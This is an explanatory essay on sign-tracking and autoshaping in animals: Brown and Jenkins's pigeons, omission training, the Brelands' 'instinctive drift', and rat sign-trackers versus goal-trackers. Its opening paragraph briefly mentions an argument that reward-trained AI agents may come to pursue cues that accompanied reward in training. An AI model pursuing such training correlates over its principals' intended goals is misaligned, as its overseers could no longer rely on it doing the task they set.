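# Sign-tracking and incentive salience: how cues for reward come to be wanted themselves

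## Pavlovian learning and the discovery of autoshaping

A pigeon that regularly sees a small disc light up just before grain arrives will start to peck the disc, even though the grain comes whether or not it pecks. Psychologists call this sign-tracking, which means approaching and touching a signal for reward when doing so earns nothing. Rats do it with levers, which they lick and gnaw. Since the late 1960s, researchers have used sign-tracking to study how a signal for something good becomes attractive itself. The behaviour also features in an argument that artificial agents trained with rewards may come to pursue whatever accompanied reward in training. How well the animal evidence supports that argument depends on exactly what the animals do and why.

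### Cues, rewards and two kinds of learning

A reward is something an animal will consume or work for, such as food for a hungry bird. A cue is a signal, such as a light, a tone, or a lever that slides out of the wall, that is neutral until an experimenter pairs it with a reward. Textbooks call it a "conditioned stimulus". In Pavlovian learning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who studied salivation in dogs, an animal learns that one event signals another, and the second event comes whatever the animal does. In instrumental, or operant, learning, the animal learns from the consequences of its own actions. In the classic example, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with various latches, and over repeated trials they came to work the right latch sooner because that let them out to a piece of food.

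The two kinds of learning are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, point out that an action always happens in the presence of some sights and sounds, so when the action is rewarded, those sights and sounds have come just before the reward. A cat that works a latch and then eats has also experienced a Pavlovian pairing of the latch with food. An experimenter can pair a light with food regardless of what the animal does, but nobody has found a way to reward an action without any cue preceding the reward.

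Cues can also take over part of the reward's role in instrumental learning. A familiar cue is a conditioned reinforcer if an animal learns a new action, such as pressing an unfamiliar bar, when the action produces only the cue and no reward. Approaching a cue and working to produce it are separate measures, and an animal could in principle do the first without the second.

Theorists often describe this kind of learning with a quantity called the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before:

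δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The error is δ (delta), and r is the reward arriving now. V(now) is the value of the situation the animal is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering, where value means the reward the animal expects from that point on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of future reward. Suppose grain is worth 1, a pigeon has come to value the lit key at 0.8 and the dull wait between trials at 0.1, and γ is 0.9. When the key lights up, no grain has arrived yet, so r is 0 and δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62.

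So the light alone produces a positive error, before the bird has eaten anything. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now), which spreads value back from the grain to the light, and from the light to whatever reliably comes before it. As the light's value approaches that of the grain, the grain produces a smaller error. On the first trial, when the grain was completely unexpected, δ was 1; now, leaving aside whatever follows the meal, it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. However, the formula doesn't specify where the animal goes, so a pigeon with an accurate estimate of the light's value could walk to the feeder and wait there.

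An animal can acquire values of this sort in two ways. In model-free learning, it stores a value built up from experience and retrieves it when the cue appears. In model-based learning, it stores which events follow which (light, then grain) and computes the light's value from the grain's current value to it. The two methods give different results when the grain's value changes. If the bird has just eaten its fill, the model-based value drops at once, whereas a stored value of 0.8 stays the same until new experience changes it.

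### The pigeons that trained themselves

Before 1968, a researcher who needed a pigeon to peck a key, a disc on the wall, normally trained it by hand. The researcher gave the bird food when it turned slightly towards the key, then withheld food until it took a step towards it, then until its head moved forward, and finally until its beak touched the key. This technique, called shaping, was routine preparation for experiments on instrumental learning. The pigeon's key peck and the rat's lever press were the standard examples of instrumental actions.

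Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, got pigeons to peck a key without a trainer shaping the behavior. On each trial they lit the key briefly and then presented food, regardless of what the bird did. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once over two sessions of 80 trials each. Most birds made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. Wessells (1974), in *The effects of reinforcement upon the prepecking behaviors of pigeons*, gives the average for the same work as 45 pairings, and a few slow birds would be enough to raise the average above that range. The procedure was called autoshaping because the birds seemed to shape their own behavior.

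The exact timings vary between laboratories. In Wessells's version, the birds first learned to eat from the feeder while the key stayed dark. He then lit the key for six seconds and immediately followed it with four seconds of access to grain, twenty times a session, at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds. To keep the birds hungry, he held them at 80% of the weight they would reach with unlimited food.

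The method appealed partly because it saved time and labour. Brown (1968) recommended it for this reason in *Some Effects of Unconditional Reinforcement in the Pigeon*, his doctoral thesis under Jenkins, and noted that it produced the peck "with surprising regularity". But the result was awkward for theory. B. F. Skinner, who founded the study of operant behaviour, held that Pavlovian learning mostly concerned glands and smooth muscle, and that it let new stimuli trigger old responses without teaching new ones. Behaviour that acts on the outside world was supposed to be learned through its consequences. The peck, the field's standard example of such behaviour, had now appeared in almost every bird after a purely Pavlovian procedure. Researchers who had spent hours rewarding small head movements to train the peck had to ask what, if anything, those rewards had contributed.

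The older view could explain why a bird kept pecking the key, but not why it first pecked. Grain came soon after every lighting of the key, so a bird that happened to peck would find food a moment later, and this accident might strengthen the peck just as a trainer's reward would. But no earlier peck could have been rewarded before the first one. Brown and Jenkins therefore concentrated on the first peck. They compared birds that saw the light and then got food with birds that got food and then saw the light, and with others for which the two came unpaired. First pecks depended on food closely following the light.

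### Could the approach have been rewarded?

Wessells found a gap in this argument. He noted that movements tied to the light appear after only ten or twenty pairings, well before the typical first peck, and these movements happen when grain is about to arrive. The grain might therefore accidentally reward looking at the key and walking up to it, and a bird standing with its beak in front of a bright disc is close to pecking it. Trainers who shape pigeons by hand use this same progression.

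He filmed three untrained pigeons and played the tape back at a tenth of normal speed, scoring every look at the key, every movement towards it and every peck. (Two observers who scored the same trials agreed closely, with correlations from .87 for looks to .99 for pecks.) In all three birds, looking and approaching became more frequent before pecking began, both in the last two seconds before the grain and earlier in the trial. In further experiments he found that approach, unlike pecking, died out when it prevented the bird from getting grain, and that whether a bird came to peck was related to whether its earlier approaches had coincided with food. He concluded that explaining autoshaping requires both the pairing of light with food and the consequences of the bird's behaviour. The first experiment used only three birds and the second only two, so the evidence for how much each factor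 contributes is weak, but it does show that the first-peck argument is not conclusive.

One experiment used a barrier to separate learning about the key light from reward for pecking it. In the first phase, the barrier kept pigeons from reaching the key or the feeder, but not from seeing the light or seeing and hearing the feeder. One group received the light and feeder together, a second received them at random, and a third received neither. All the birds then went through ordinary autoshaping without the barrier. The paired group started pecking fastest, followed by the group that had seen neither, and then the random group. Birds can evidently learn a good deal about the light before any peck could be rewarded. The random group had seen the light and feeder many times, so its slowness suggests that those birds had learned that the light did not predict the feeder.

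### A light that predicts food

This suggests that pairing a cue with food is not enough to make a pigeon peck at it. The cue must also help the bird predict when food will come. In *Pavlovian appetitive contingencies and approach versus withdrawal to conditioned stimuli in pigeons*, Wasserman, Franklin and Hearst tried lighting the key without food, lighting it and giving food at random, and giving food before the light. None of these produced pecking or consistent movement towards or away from the key.

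Elkan Gamzu and David Williams also found evidence that pairing a lit key with food is not enough to make pigeons peck it. They kept the pairings but gave the birds extra grain while the key was dark, so the lit key no longer signaled when food was likely. According to the Behaviorist Book Club's summary of their 1973 paper, *Associative factors underlying the pigeon's key pecking in auto-shaping procedures*, this free food can abolish the pecking, even though food still follows the light as before.

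An experiment with two keys separates pairing from prediction more clearly. Identical lights came on together on the left and right keys, and grain always followed. On three of every four occasions, the right light came on alone and no grain followed. Both lights were therefore paired with food equally often, but only the left one reliably predicted it. All four birds came to peck the left key.

Birds also peck at things that don't predict food. One of Wessells's three birds pecked the key the first time it lit up, before any pairing, though it only began to peck reliably later. All three at some point pecked other things in the chamber, such as the house light and the loudspeaker. After a series of feedings without the key light, 30% of chicks also pecked a lit key that had never been followed by food. Hungry birds that have recently found food in a place seem ready to peck at whatever stands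 out there. Control groups are therefore needed to show how much birds peck when the light predicts nothing. In most of these groups, the birds peck little.

### The long box, and the names for what animals do

In a standard chamber the key and the feeder are close together, so a bird that approaches one also gets close to the other. This makes it hard to tell attraction to the light from attraction to the food. In 1974, Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins addressed this problem by building a long box with the key and the feeder well apart. Pigeons still went to the lit key and pecked it, even though this took them away from where grain was about to appear and they had to travel back before they could eat.

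This rules out the idea that the birds only peck keys that lie in their path. It also weakens the idea that accidental reward explains the pecking, since pecks at the far key never led directly to eating, though grain still arrived on those trials. A more direct test is to cancel the grain whenever the bird pecks, and many pigeons still keep pecking.

Hearst and Jenkins introduced the term sign-tracking for behaviour of this kind. They borrowed "sign" from the psychologist Edward Tolman, who thought that animals learn what signifies what in their surroundings. They also used the idea to explain an old oddity in discrimination learning. Pigeons easily learn to tell a plain lit key from one with a small black dot when the dot appears on the trials with food, but learn much less well when it appears on the trials without food. In the first case, a bird that tracks the best available sign of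 food pecks at the dot, so it stops pecking when there is no dot. In the second case, the best sign is the lit key itself, which is there on every trial, so the bird keeps pecking it.

Rats respond to a food cue in different ways, which made a second term necessary. The usual cue is a retractable lever, which slides into the chamber, stays for some seconds, and withdraws as a food pellet drops into a cup nearby. Some rats go to the lever and gnaw it. Others go to the food cup as soon as the lever appears and wait there, behaviour that Robert Boakes described in 1977 and that is now called goal-tracking. Both responses are Pavlovian, since the pellet comes in either case. Waiting at the cup, though it looks more sensible, does not make the pellet come sooner.

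Whether an animal approaches the cue or the place where food arrives depends partly on the cue. Lewon and Domjan describe a comparison by Cleland and Davey, who paired food with either a localized light or a clicker. Rats approached the light, but they explored the food cup in response to the clicker, perhaps because a sound gives an animal so little to approach and handle. The certainty of food also matters. Rats tend to contact a lever more when food follows it only some of the time than when food follows it every time, which would be unexpected if contact simply rose with the likelihood of food. Rats also differ from one another, even in the same chamber with the same lever and pellets.

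### Other species and other rewards

Autoshaping is common enough among birds for researchers to use it as a training tool. In *A Refined Method for Studying Foraging Behaviour and Body Mass*, four of six untrained European starlings pecked the key in the first session of free pairings, and all six did in the second. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes its use with zoo penguins to get them to spend more time at a feeding device in their pool, and so more time swimming. Neither study tested why the animals approach the cue.

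Most of the evidence from mammals comes from rats. The first experiment with levers, by Peterson and colleagues, used one on each side wall of the chamber. According to Lewon and Domjan, one lever came out for 15 seconds and was always followed by food, while the other came out and was never followed by food. The rats contacted the first lever far more than the second, and contacted it less once food stopped following it.

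An animal's behavior toward the cue depends on the reward. Pigeons deprived of both food and water, and given a separate signal for each, mostly make eating movements at the food signal and drinking movements at the water signal. When the reward is sexual, an animal may try to copulate with the cue. These observations suggest that the cue comes to stand in for the reward, and that the pigeon pecks the key as though it were grain. Peterson and colleagues also tested rats whose only reward was electrical stimulation of the brain, which gives an animal nothing to eat, drink or hold. These rats approached the lever too, and mostly sniffed and pawed at it.

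## Approach to a cue when approaching it costs the food

If accidental reward keeps a pigeon pecking at a lit key, the pecking should stop once every peck cancels the grain. David and Harriet Williams tested this prediction in *Auto-maintenance in the Pigeon* (1969). They used Brown and Jenkins's procedure, except that a peck turned the light off at once and cancelled the grain for that trial. If the bird didn't peck, the light went off after six seconds and grain arrived as usual. Psychologists call this omission training, or negative automaintenance.

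Under this rule, food never follows a peck on the same trial, and a bird can get all the food by not pecking the key. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) report in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that most of the birds pecked anyway, though less than in ordinary autoshaping. Other laboratories have found similar persistence in rats, rabbits, Japanese quail and dogs.

### How much food the birds lost

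A pigeon lost the food on every trial in which it pecked, so the share of trials with a peck is also the share of food lost. That share varied widely among the 13 pigeons in the 1969 experiments, and one bird kept more than 90% of its food. In 1972, Schwartz's *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* compared the 13 with four pigeons he had trained on a variant of the procedure. His birds pecked on 47%, 50%, 65% and 66% of trials, while ten of the original 13 pecked on fewer than 47%.

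After the basic experiment, Williams and Williams ran a control for two other explanations, that the birds were generalizing from something else they pecked and that any change in the light would have made them peck. They then lit a second key alongside the key that cancelled the food when pecked. Pecks at the second key had no effect, and pigeons that could not stop pecking switched to it. The experimenters also swapped the roles of the two keys several times without warning.

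The two lights came on together, so food followed each about equally often. Pairing with food therefore can't by itself explain why the birds preferred the harmless key. They could evidently learn that pecking the other key prevented food, yet they kept pecking it when it was the only key available.

The last experiment added a key that stayed lit both during and between trials, so its light did not predict when grain was due. In their simulation of the birds' choices, Lesaint and colleagues assume that a light loses some of its attraction whenever it stays on between trials.

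### Sensitivity to the cost

In omission training, a peck cancels the food, and because the bird pecks, food also follows the light less often. Either change could reduce pecking. Schwartz and Williams separated the two in their 1972 paper, *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, by giving eight pigeons two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecks had no effect, and the experimenters matched the frequency of grain to what the same bird had obtained on red trials. A bird that lost grain on 40% of red trials would also go without it on 40% of white ones. Researchers call such matched trials "yoked".

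All eight birds pecked the white key much more than the red one, and they preferred white when both keys occasionally lit up together. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour shifted accordingly. However, they did not stop pecking the key that lost them food when they pecked it.

Yoking can't make the two kinds of trial identical, because grain sometimes followed a peck at the white key by chance but never followed a peck at the red one. The difference in pecking may therefore reflect accidental reward on white trials as much as the loss of grain on red ones. Either way, the consequences of a peck affected later pecking, which a purely Pavlovian account leaves out.

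Some pecking survives omission training, perhaps partly because pigeons make more than one kind of peck. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long the beak stayed in contact with the key. Under omission training, nearly all pecks were shorter than 20 milliseconds. On schedules that rewarded a set number of pecks, or the first peck after a set time, with food, pecks were generally two to five times as long. A bird's first pecks were short under every procedure. Rewarding only pecks of certain durations changed the number of long pecks but not the number of short ones.

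One proposal is that short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food increases them directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. If so, an automatic recorder that counts every contact as one peck combines two kinds of behaviour, and a bird could learn that pecking cancels the food yet still make short pecks. The proposal also implies that omission training should never eliminate short pecks, so it would be wrong if such training did.

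### Food on the trials without a peck

A simple Pavlovian explanation starts from the trials on which the bird does not peck. On those trials the light comes on and grain follows, exactly as in autoshaping, and this restores the light's attraction for the trials to come. The prediction error from the previous section shows where the process settles. Let the grain be worth 1, let V be the value of the light, and let p be the share of trials on which the bird pecks. Grain then produces an error of 1 − V, and a cancelled meal produces an error of −V. The value stops changing when these balance:

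(1 − p)(1 − V) − pV = 0, which gives V = 1 − p

The light would be most attractive to a bird that never pecked, because grain would follow every light, and its attraction would fade if the bird always pecked and so never got grain. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of trials on which a bird pecks, p, equals the strength of the attraction, V. The bird then settles at pecking on half the trials. If it is only half as responsive, so that p = V/2, it pecks on a third of trials, grain follows on the other two-thirds, and V is two-thirds. On this account, any bird attracted to the light keeps losing some food, and the amount depends on how strongly the attraction drives pecking.

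Woodard, Ballinger and Bitterman (1974), in *Autoshaping*, report evidence for this account, but also evidence that it is incomplete. They first autoshaped pigeons to three key colours. Pecking one colour then produced food, pecking the second (the omission colour) cancelled food that would otherwise have come, and the third came without food. In general the birds pecked the omission colour more than the colour without food, as expected if food on the trials without a peck keeps the light attractive. But they pecked most at the colour where pecking produced food, so the consequences of pecking mattered too.

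### Is the light going off a reward?

In the standard procedure, the darkening of the key may also act as a reward. On a trial without a peck, the key goes dark just as grain arrives, so the darkening is paired with food and may become a conditioned reinforcer. A peck makes the key go dark immediately. If the darkening is a reinforcer, each peck would lose the bird the grain but still bring a small reward.

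Like the Pavlovian account, this one implies that pecking will rise and fall. The more the bird pecks, the more often darkness comes without grain, and the weaker the effect of darkness becomes. As pecking subsides, grain follows darkness again and the effect recovers. Williams and Williams's pigeons did show such swings, but these don't show which explanation is right.

Schwartz designed his four-bird experiment to test this account. He left the key lit until the grain was taken away, so that darkness came with the end of a meal and should have been, if anything, unpleasant. For two of the birds, a peck still turned the light off and ended the trial. For the other two, a peck lost the grain but did not affect the light, which stayed on for its full six seconds. These two birds pecked on 65% and 66% of trials.

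A separate experiment with 12 pigeons had contrary results. Seven of the birds never took up pecking when pecks turned off the light and prevented access to grain. Five did, and four of those went on to a procedure in which a peck could not immediately turn the light off. Three of the four stopped pecking.

Both tests are tiny, and they may differ in other ways besides their results. Schwartz kept the key lit during the meal, so the light overlapped with the food, which he thought strengthened the pairing. His experiment shows that pigeons can persist without any reward from darkness, but darkness may still contribute when the light goes off before the grain arrives, as it normally does.

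### Treating the key as food

None of this explains why the bird pecks the light instead of, say, bobbing its head at it. According to stimulus substitution, a theory that goes back to Pavlov, the cue comes to trigger the behaviour that the reward itself triggers. On this account, a pigeon pecks the key because pigeons peck grain. Since the consequences of pecking did not produce the behaviour, the bird keeps pecking even when this loses it food.

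The best evidence is the form of the peck, which resembles eating when the reward is grain and drinking when it is water. Jenkins and Moore (1973), in *The form of the auto-shaped response with food or water reinforcers*, confirmed this with high-speed photography, measurements of the force on the key, and judges' ratings of the movements on film and videotape. A close observer can tell the two apart by the beak, since an eating pigeon opens it in separate movements that vary with the size of the food, while a drinking pigeon makes small, rhythmic movements that hardly vary.

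Adult pigeons, however, may peck the key out of habit, because food has rewarded their pecks thousands of times. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested chicks without this history. They force-fed the chicks from hatching, so that none had ever approached or touched food or water on its own. They then gave the chicks omission training, with food, water or sand forced into the beak as the reward. The chicks approached a key paired with food or water and directed feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do this when the key signalled sand, and they responded little to a key unrelated to food or water. This behaviour therefore requires neither a habit of pecking food nor an accidental reward for approaching the key.

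In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons...*, Schwartz (1973) used one key colour to signal food and another to signal an electric shock. A peck at either signal prevented the event it predicted. The pigeons pecked at the food signal and so lost food, but they did not peck at the shock signal, where pecking would have spared them the shock. Their pecking followed what the light predicted rather than the consequences of pecking.

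Stimulus substitution still fits some details badly. Brown and Jenkins had doubts about it from the start, because their birds' pecking at the light grew out of looking around and investigating, which do not resemble eating. They also suspected that a different kind of signal would have produced different behaviour. The rats that approached a lever signalling brain stimulation are even harder for the theory to explain, since that reward involves no eating movement to transfer to the lever. A peck is also aimed at something, unlike salivation, the theory's model response.

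Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) raised this last objection in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They judged stimulus substitution a better explanation than reward, but not a fully satisfactory one. They had repeated an experiment in which Skinner fed pigeons on a timer and saw them develop odd rituals, which he attributed to accidental reward. Staddon and Simmelhag gave four birds grain regardless of what they did, in some phases every 12 seconds. Early in each 12-second interval, the birds turned in circles, flapped or pecked the floor, which varied a good deal between birds. Six to eight seconds after the last meal, all four began pecking at the wall that held the feeder, and they usually continued until the next meal.

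One bird's behavior is especially hard to explain by the accidental-reward account. When food came at irregular intervals, this bird spent the moments before each delivery with its head in the feeder opening, a habit that the food almost certainly rewarded. After the switch to regular intervals, it pecked the wall instead. Pigeons seem to start pecking when food is due, whether or not there is a light to peck at, and a lit key then gives the pecks a target.

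### When omission training worked

By contrast, Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, found that 17 to 27 sessions of omission training almost abolished pecking in every condition, reducing the average to 1.3 pecks a minute. Some of their 12 pigeons had a short history of autoshaping (14 to 16 sessions), some had a long one (168 to 237 sessions), and others had learned to peck for food over 4 to 10 sessions.

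Part of the contrast may come from comparing the share of trials with a peck, which Williams and Williams reported, with a rate per minute. Converting the rate to pecks per trial does not remove the conflict, though. If the rate covers only the time the key was lit, and each trial lasted six seconds as in Schwartz's experiment, 1.3 pecks a minute is about one peck in eight trials. Averages may also hide changes within a session. Four pigeons in *Within-session changes in responding during autoshaping and automaintenance procedures* (1996) usually pecked at different rates at different points in an autoshaping session.

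A more promising difference is what a peck did to the light. In the 1969 procedure, a peck darkened the key and ended the trial. Sanabria and colleagues left the light on for a fixed time whether or not the bird pecked, and gave food only if it had not touched the key. If darkness is a reward, their birds had one less reason to peck, and three of the four pigeons in the earlier test had stopped under similar conditions. The exception is Schwartz's two birds, which kept pecking a light they could not turn off. His light also stayed on through the meal.

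Prior training seems less likely to be the cause, because birds with 15 sessions and birds with 200 ended up behaving in much the same way. Lesaint and colleagues suggest instead that one laboratory had more pigeons drawn to the light and the other had more drawn to the feeder. Their simulation can reproduce both results on that assumption. But they set its parameters by hand and used the same model of the task for both procedures, so differences between the birds had to account for most of the difference in results.

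Whatever its cause, the 2006 result limits two of the explanations above. When pecking almost stops, food follows the light on nearly every trial, so the light's Pavlovian value should be close to its maximum, and birds that had recently pecked such a light freely should start again. They did not, so the loss of food after pecking must have been holding them back. This result is also hard to explain if short pecks are immune to consequences. Omission training reliably reveals a conflict between the attraction of the light and the loss of food for touching it, but birds do not always keep pecking.

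### Coins, capsules and a moving food cup

Eight years before the omission experiments, *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described something similar outside the laboratory. The Brelands were professional animal trainers who had used rewards to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. They taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. The raccoon easily learned to pick up the coin but had trouble letting go, and rubbed it against the inside of the box before releasing it. When the trainers required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box, sometimes for minutes. This behavior got worse over time, although it brought no food.

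Pigs did much the same with large wooden coins, which they had to carry to a "piggy bank", usually four or five for each reward. At first they worked quickly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and drop it again. One eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet and did not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier did not help.

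About a fifth of the chickens in another display failed in a similar way. They were supposed to peck plastic capsules off a slide to customers, but they dragged capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor instead. Some did this with more than half of the capsules they received. The birds had first learned to peck stationary capsules, and the trouble almost always began only when the capsules came rolling down the slide. Other chickens pulled a loop that made a toy bat hit a ball, and a cage had always kept them from touching the ball. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field and pecked it.

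Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift". They argued that learned behaviour gives way to the species' natural ways of getting food: raccoons rub and wash prey, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods and kill insects. Staddon and Simmelhag grouped these cases with autoshaping, because in both an animal directs feeding behaviour at a neutral object that comes before food. The two explanations are compatible, since pairing with food could determine which object the animal approaches and instinct could determine what it does with it. But the evidence consists of trainers' observations without control groups. The raccoon and the pigs also had to pick up the coins to earn food, so their cases are less clear than that of a pigeon that only has to leave a key alone.

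Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, ran a controlled experiment in which approaching the food drove it away. He tested 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick whenever the chick moved. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so a 10-centimetre step towards it widened the gap by 10 centimetres and a 10-centimetre step away narrowed the gap by 10. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a 10-centimetre step towards it narrowed the gap by 5 centimetres.

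The control chicks did well, but the chicks that had to walk away from the food cup failed to learn to do so, even though each step in the right direction closed twice as much distance as it did for the controls. Having to walk away is a stricter demand than that of omission training, in which a bird only has to refrain from pecking and can wait at the feeder. A chick that runs at a food cup is approaching the signal and the food at the same time, so the runway cannot show which one attracts it.

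## Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Pigeons in omission training lost anywhere from almost none of their food to more than half. Rats also vary widely in how they respond to a cue, even when approaching it doesn't lose them any food. Researchers call a rat that mostly goes to the cue a sign-tracker and one that mostly goes to the food cup a goal-tracker, and much of the later work on reward cues compares the two. The conclusions researchers can draw from this comparison depend on how they sort the rats, and on whether sign-trackers and goal-trackers are two kinds of rat or two ends of a range.

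### The lever test and its index

*Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) describes the test that Terry Robinson's laboratory at the University of Michigan ran for six years. A rat first learns to take banana-flavoured pellets from a food cup while a lever stays inside the wall. It then gets 25 trials a day for five days, spaced 30 to 150 seconds apart. In each trial, the lit lever slides out beside the cup for 8 seconds, then withdraws, and a pellet immediately drops into the cup. The rats have unlimited food in their home cages, so unlike Wessells's pigeons they are not especially hungry.

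The chamber records each deflection of the lever and each cup entry, which is detected when the rat's head breaks a light beam across the cup's opening. At first the laboratory ranked each batch of rats by lever contacts alone and split it into thirds. This method mislabels rats when a batch contains mostly one kind. In a batch of mostly sign-trackers, for example, the bottom third are still labeled goal-trackers. The ranking also left out cup entries, so a rat with 15 lever contacts and 100 cup entries ranked the same as a rat with 15 lever contacts and no cup entries.

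The Pavlovian conditioned approach index was meant to fix both problems. It runs from −1, a strong bias towards the cup, to +1, a strong bias towards the lever, and has three components, all measured while the lever is out:

response bias = (lever presses − cup entries) / (lever presses + cup entries)

probability difference = share of trials with a press − share of trials with a cup entry

latency score = (average delay before a cup entry − average delay before a press) / 8

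The 8 is the number of seconds the lever stays out, and using it keeps the latency score on the same scale as the other two. The rat's daily score is the average of the three, and the index is the average of its daily scores for days 4 and 5.

Suppose a rat presses the lever 45 times and enters the cup 15 times on day 4. Its response bias is 30/60 = 0.50. It presses the lever on 20 of the 25 trials and enters the cup on 10, so its probability difference is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. On average it reaches the lever after 3.0 seconds and the cup after 5.4, so its latency score is 2.4/8 = 0.30. Its score for day 4 is (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.30)/3 = 0.40. If it scores 0.50 on day 5, its index is 0.45.

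Meyer and colleagues called rats with an index of 0.5 or more sign-trackers, those at −0.5 or below goal-trackers, and the rest intermediates, so the invented rat just misses being a sign-tracker. They chose the cut-offs by going through the records of 370 rats trial by trial. Rats beyond either cut-off made only one of the two responses on more than half of the trials, while rats between the cut-offs made both on most trials. They describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary. *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* (Meyer, Cogan and Robinson, 2014) used 0.4 instead, and *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control* used 0.3. The invented rat would have counted as a sign-tracker in either study.

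Of the 1,878 male rats in the 2012 sample, 657 (35%) met the cut-off for sign-trackers, 571 (30%) met the cut-off for goal-trackers, and 650 (35%) were intermediates. On the first day, most rats' scores showed a preference for the cup, probably because they had just learned to find pellets there. By days 4 and 5, the scores formed two peaks, one towards each end of the scale.

### Three marks of an attractive cue

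Robinson's group uses the index to estimate incentive salience, the motivational attraction that a reward or its cue has for an animal, whether or not the animal feels or intends anything. A cue with incentive salience should have three properties. Animals approach it, they will learn a new action to obtain it (which makes it a conditioned reinforcer), and it prompts them to seek the reward itself. Researchers can test the third property by presenting the cue while an animal is working for food and seeing whether it works harder. This effect is called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, and *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* lists it as the third property. Researchers can also wait until the animal has stopped working because food no longer comes, then see whether the cue makes it start again.

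The index measures only approach. If it reflects something more general about how a rat treats the cue, it should predict the other two marks.

Robinson and Flagel (2008), in *Dissociating the Predictive and Incentive Motivational Properties of Reward-Related Cues*, tested the second one. After Pavlovian training, the experimenters replaced the food cup with the lever and added a hole on each side for the rat to poke its nose into. Poking into one hole brought the lever out for a few seconds, while poking into the other did nothing. The rats received no food during the 40-minute test. Sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers to make the lever appear. When Meyer and colleagues later recalculated the results with their index, it had a correlation of 0.64 with working for the lever. In a second set of rats, tested in Toronto, the correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.53 when they ranked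 the same rats by lever contacts alone.

A correlation of 0.64 means that the index accounts for about 41% of the variation in how hard the rats worked. That is a strong relation for two tests of such different behaviour, but more than half of the variation has other sources. It is also not entirely clear what the rats were working for. The lever came out within reach, so a sign-tracker may have poked to get hold of it and bite it, as it had done for days. The sight of the lever alone might have been less rewarding.

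On the third mark, a food cue revives food-seeking more strongly in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers. Transfer tests have been less useful for comparing the groups. A visible cue such as a lever can draw a rat away from its task, which hides any increase in effort. Experimenters therefore usually use sounds, which do not distinguish sign-trackers from goal-trackers.

### A lever that signals alcohol

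Villaruel and Chaudhri (2016), in *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, looked for the same pattern with alcohol as the reward. They pooled five experiments on 107 male rats that had been drinking 15% alcohol in their home cages and were neither hungry nor thirsty. For 76 of them, a lever came out for 10 seconds and a sip of alcohol followed, 12 times a session for 24 sessions. The other 31 received the same number of lever presentations and sips, but with the lever and the alcohol well apart in time, and they developed neither response to the lever.

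Of the 76 rats, 28 were goal-trackers, 16 were intermediates and 32 were sign-trackers, based on their response bias over the last eight sessions. The groups had drunk about the same amount of alcohol in their home cages, so an existing preference for alcohol does not explain which rats went to the lever.

Most of the rats then had four nose-poke tests, about a day apart. In the first, the groups did not differ reliably in how much they preferred the port that produced the lever. In the second and third, sign-trackers preferred that port, while goal-trackers and the rats with unpaired training did not. By the fourth, no group preferred it. The effect is weaker and briefer than the food results might suggest. When Villaruel and Chaudhri analyzed all four tests together, they also found no reliable evidence that the groups' preferences changed differently from test to test, so focusing on the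 second and third tests calls for some caution.

In the fourth test, sign-trackers still went for the lever far more than the other rats did when it came out, although they no longer favoured the port that brought it out. That a rat still goes for a cue when it appears is therefore poor evidence that the rat would work to make it appear.

### Prediction without attraction

Goal-trackers probably learn no less about the lever than sign-trackers do. Over the five days, they enter the cup more and more often while the lever is extended and less and less often while it is retracted, so they use the lever to tell when a pellet is coming. They also learn to approach the cup about as quickly as sign-trackers learn to approach the lever. Both responses depend on the lever being paired with food, since 51 rats that received levers and pellets separately learned neither. Meyer and colleagues add that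 the two groups do not differ systematically in learning other tasks for food.

They conclude that a cue can predict a reward without becoming attractive, and that attraction requires a further process. A cue's learned value does not determine where the animal goes, so two rats could learn the same value for the lever and still behave differently when it slides out.

I would be too quick, though, to treat equal learning as proven.

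The comparison is between the growth of two different actions, and neither directly measures the lever's value. Goal-trackers also nibble and sniff at the cup before the pellet arrives, much as sign-trackers do at the lever. So the groups may differ less in how strongly the coming food excites them than in which object they direct that excitement at. The nose-poke test helps because the cup is gone and the rat can work only for the lever, and goal-trackers work for it less than sign-trackers do.

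### How far there are two types

The scoring exaggerates the gap between the two humps in the distribution, so the rats look more sharply divided into two types than they are. A rat that touches only the lever gets a response bias of +1 whether it presses five times or a hundred, and its probability difference is +1 as long as it presses on every trial. Both measures therefore cluster rats at the ends of the scale. The latency score has this effect to a much smaller degree, because rats that respond on every trial still differ in how quickly they respond.

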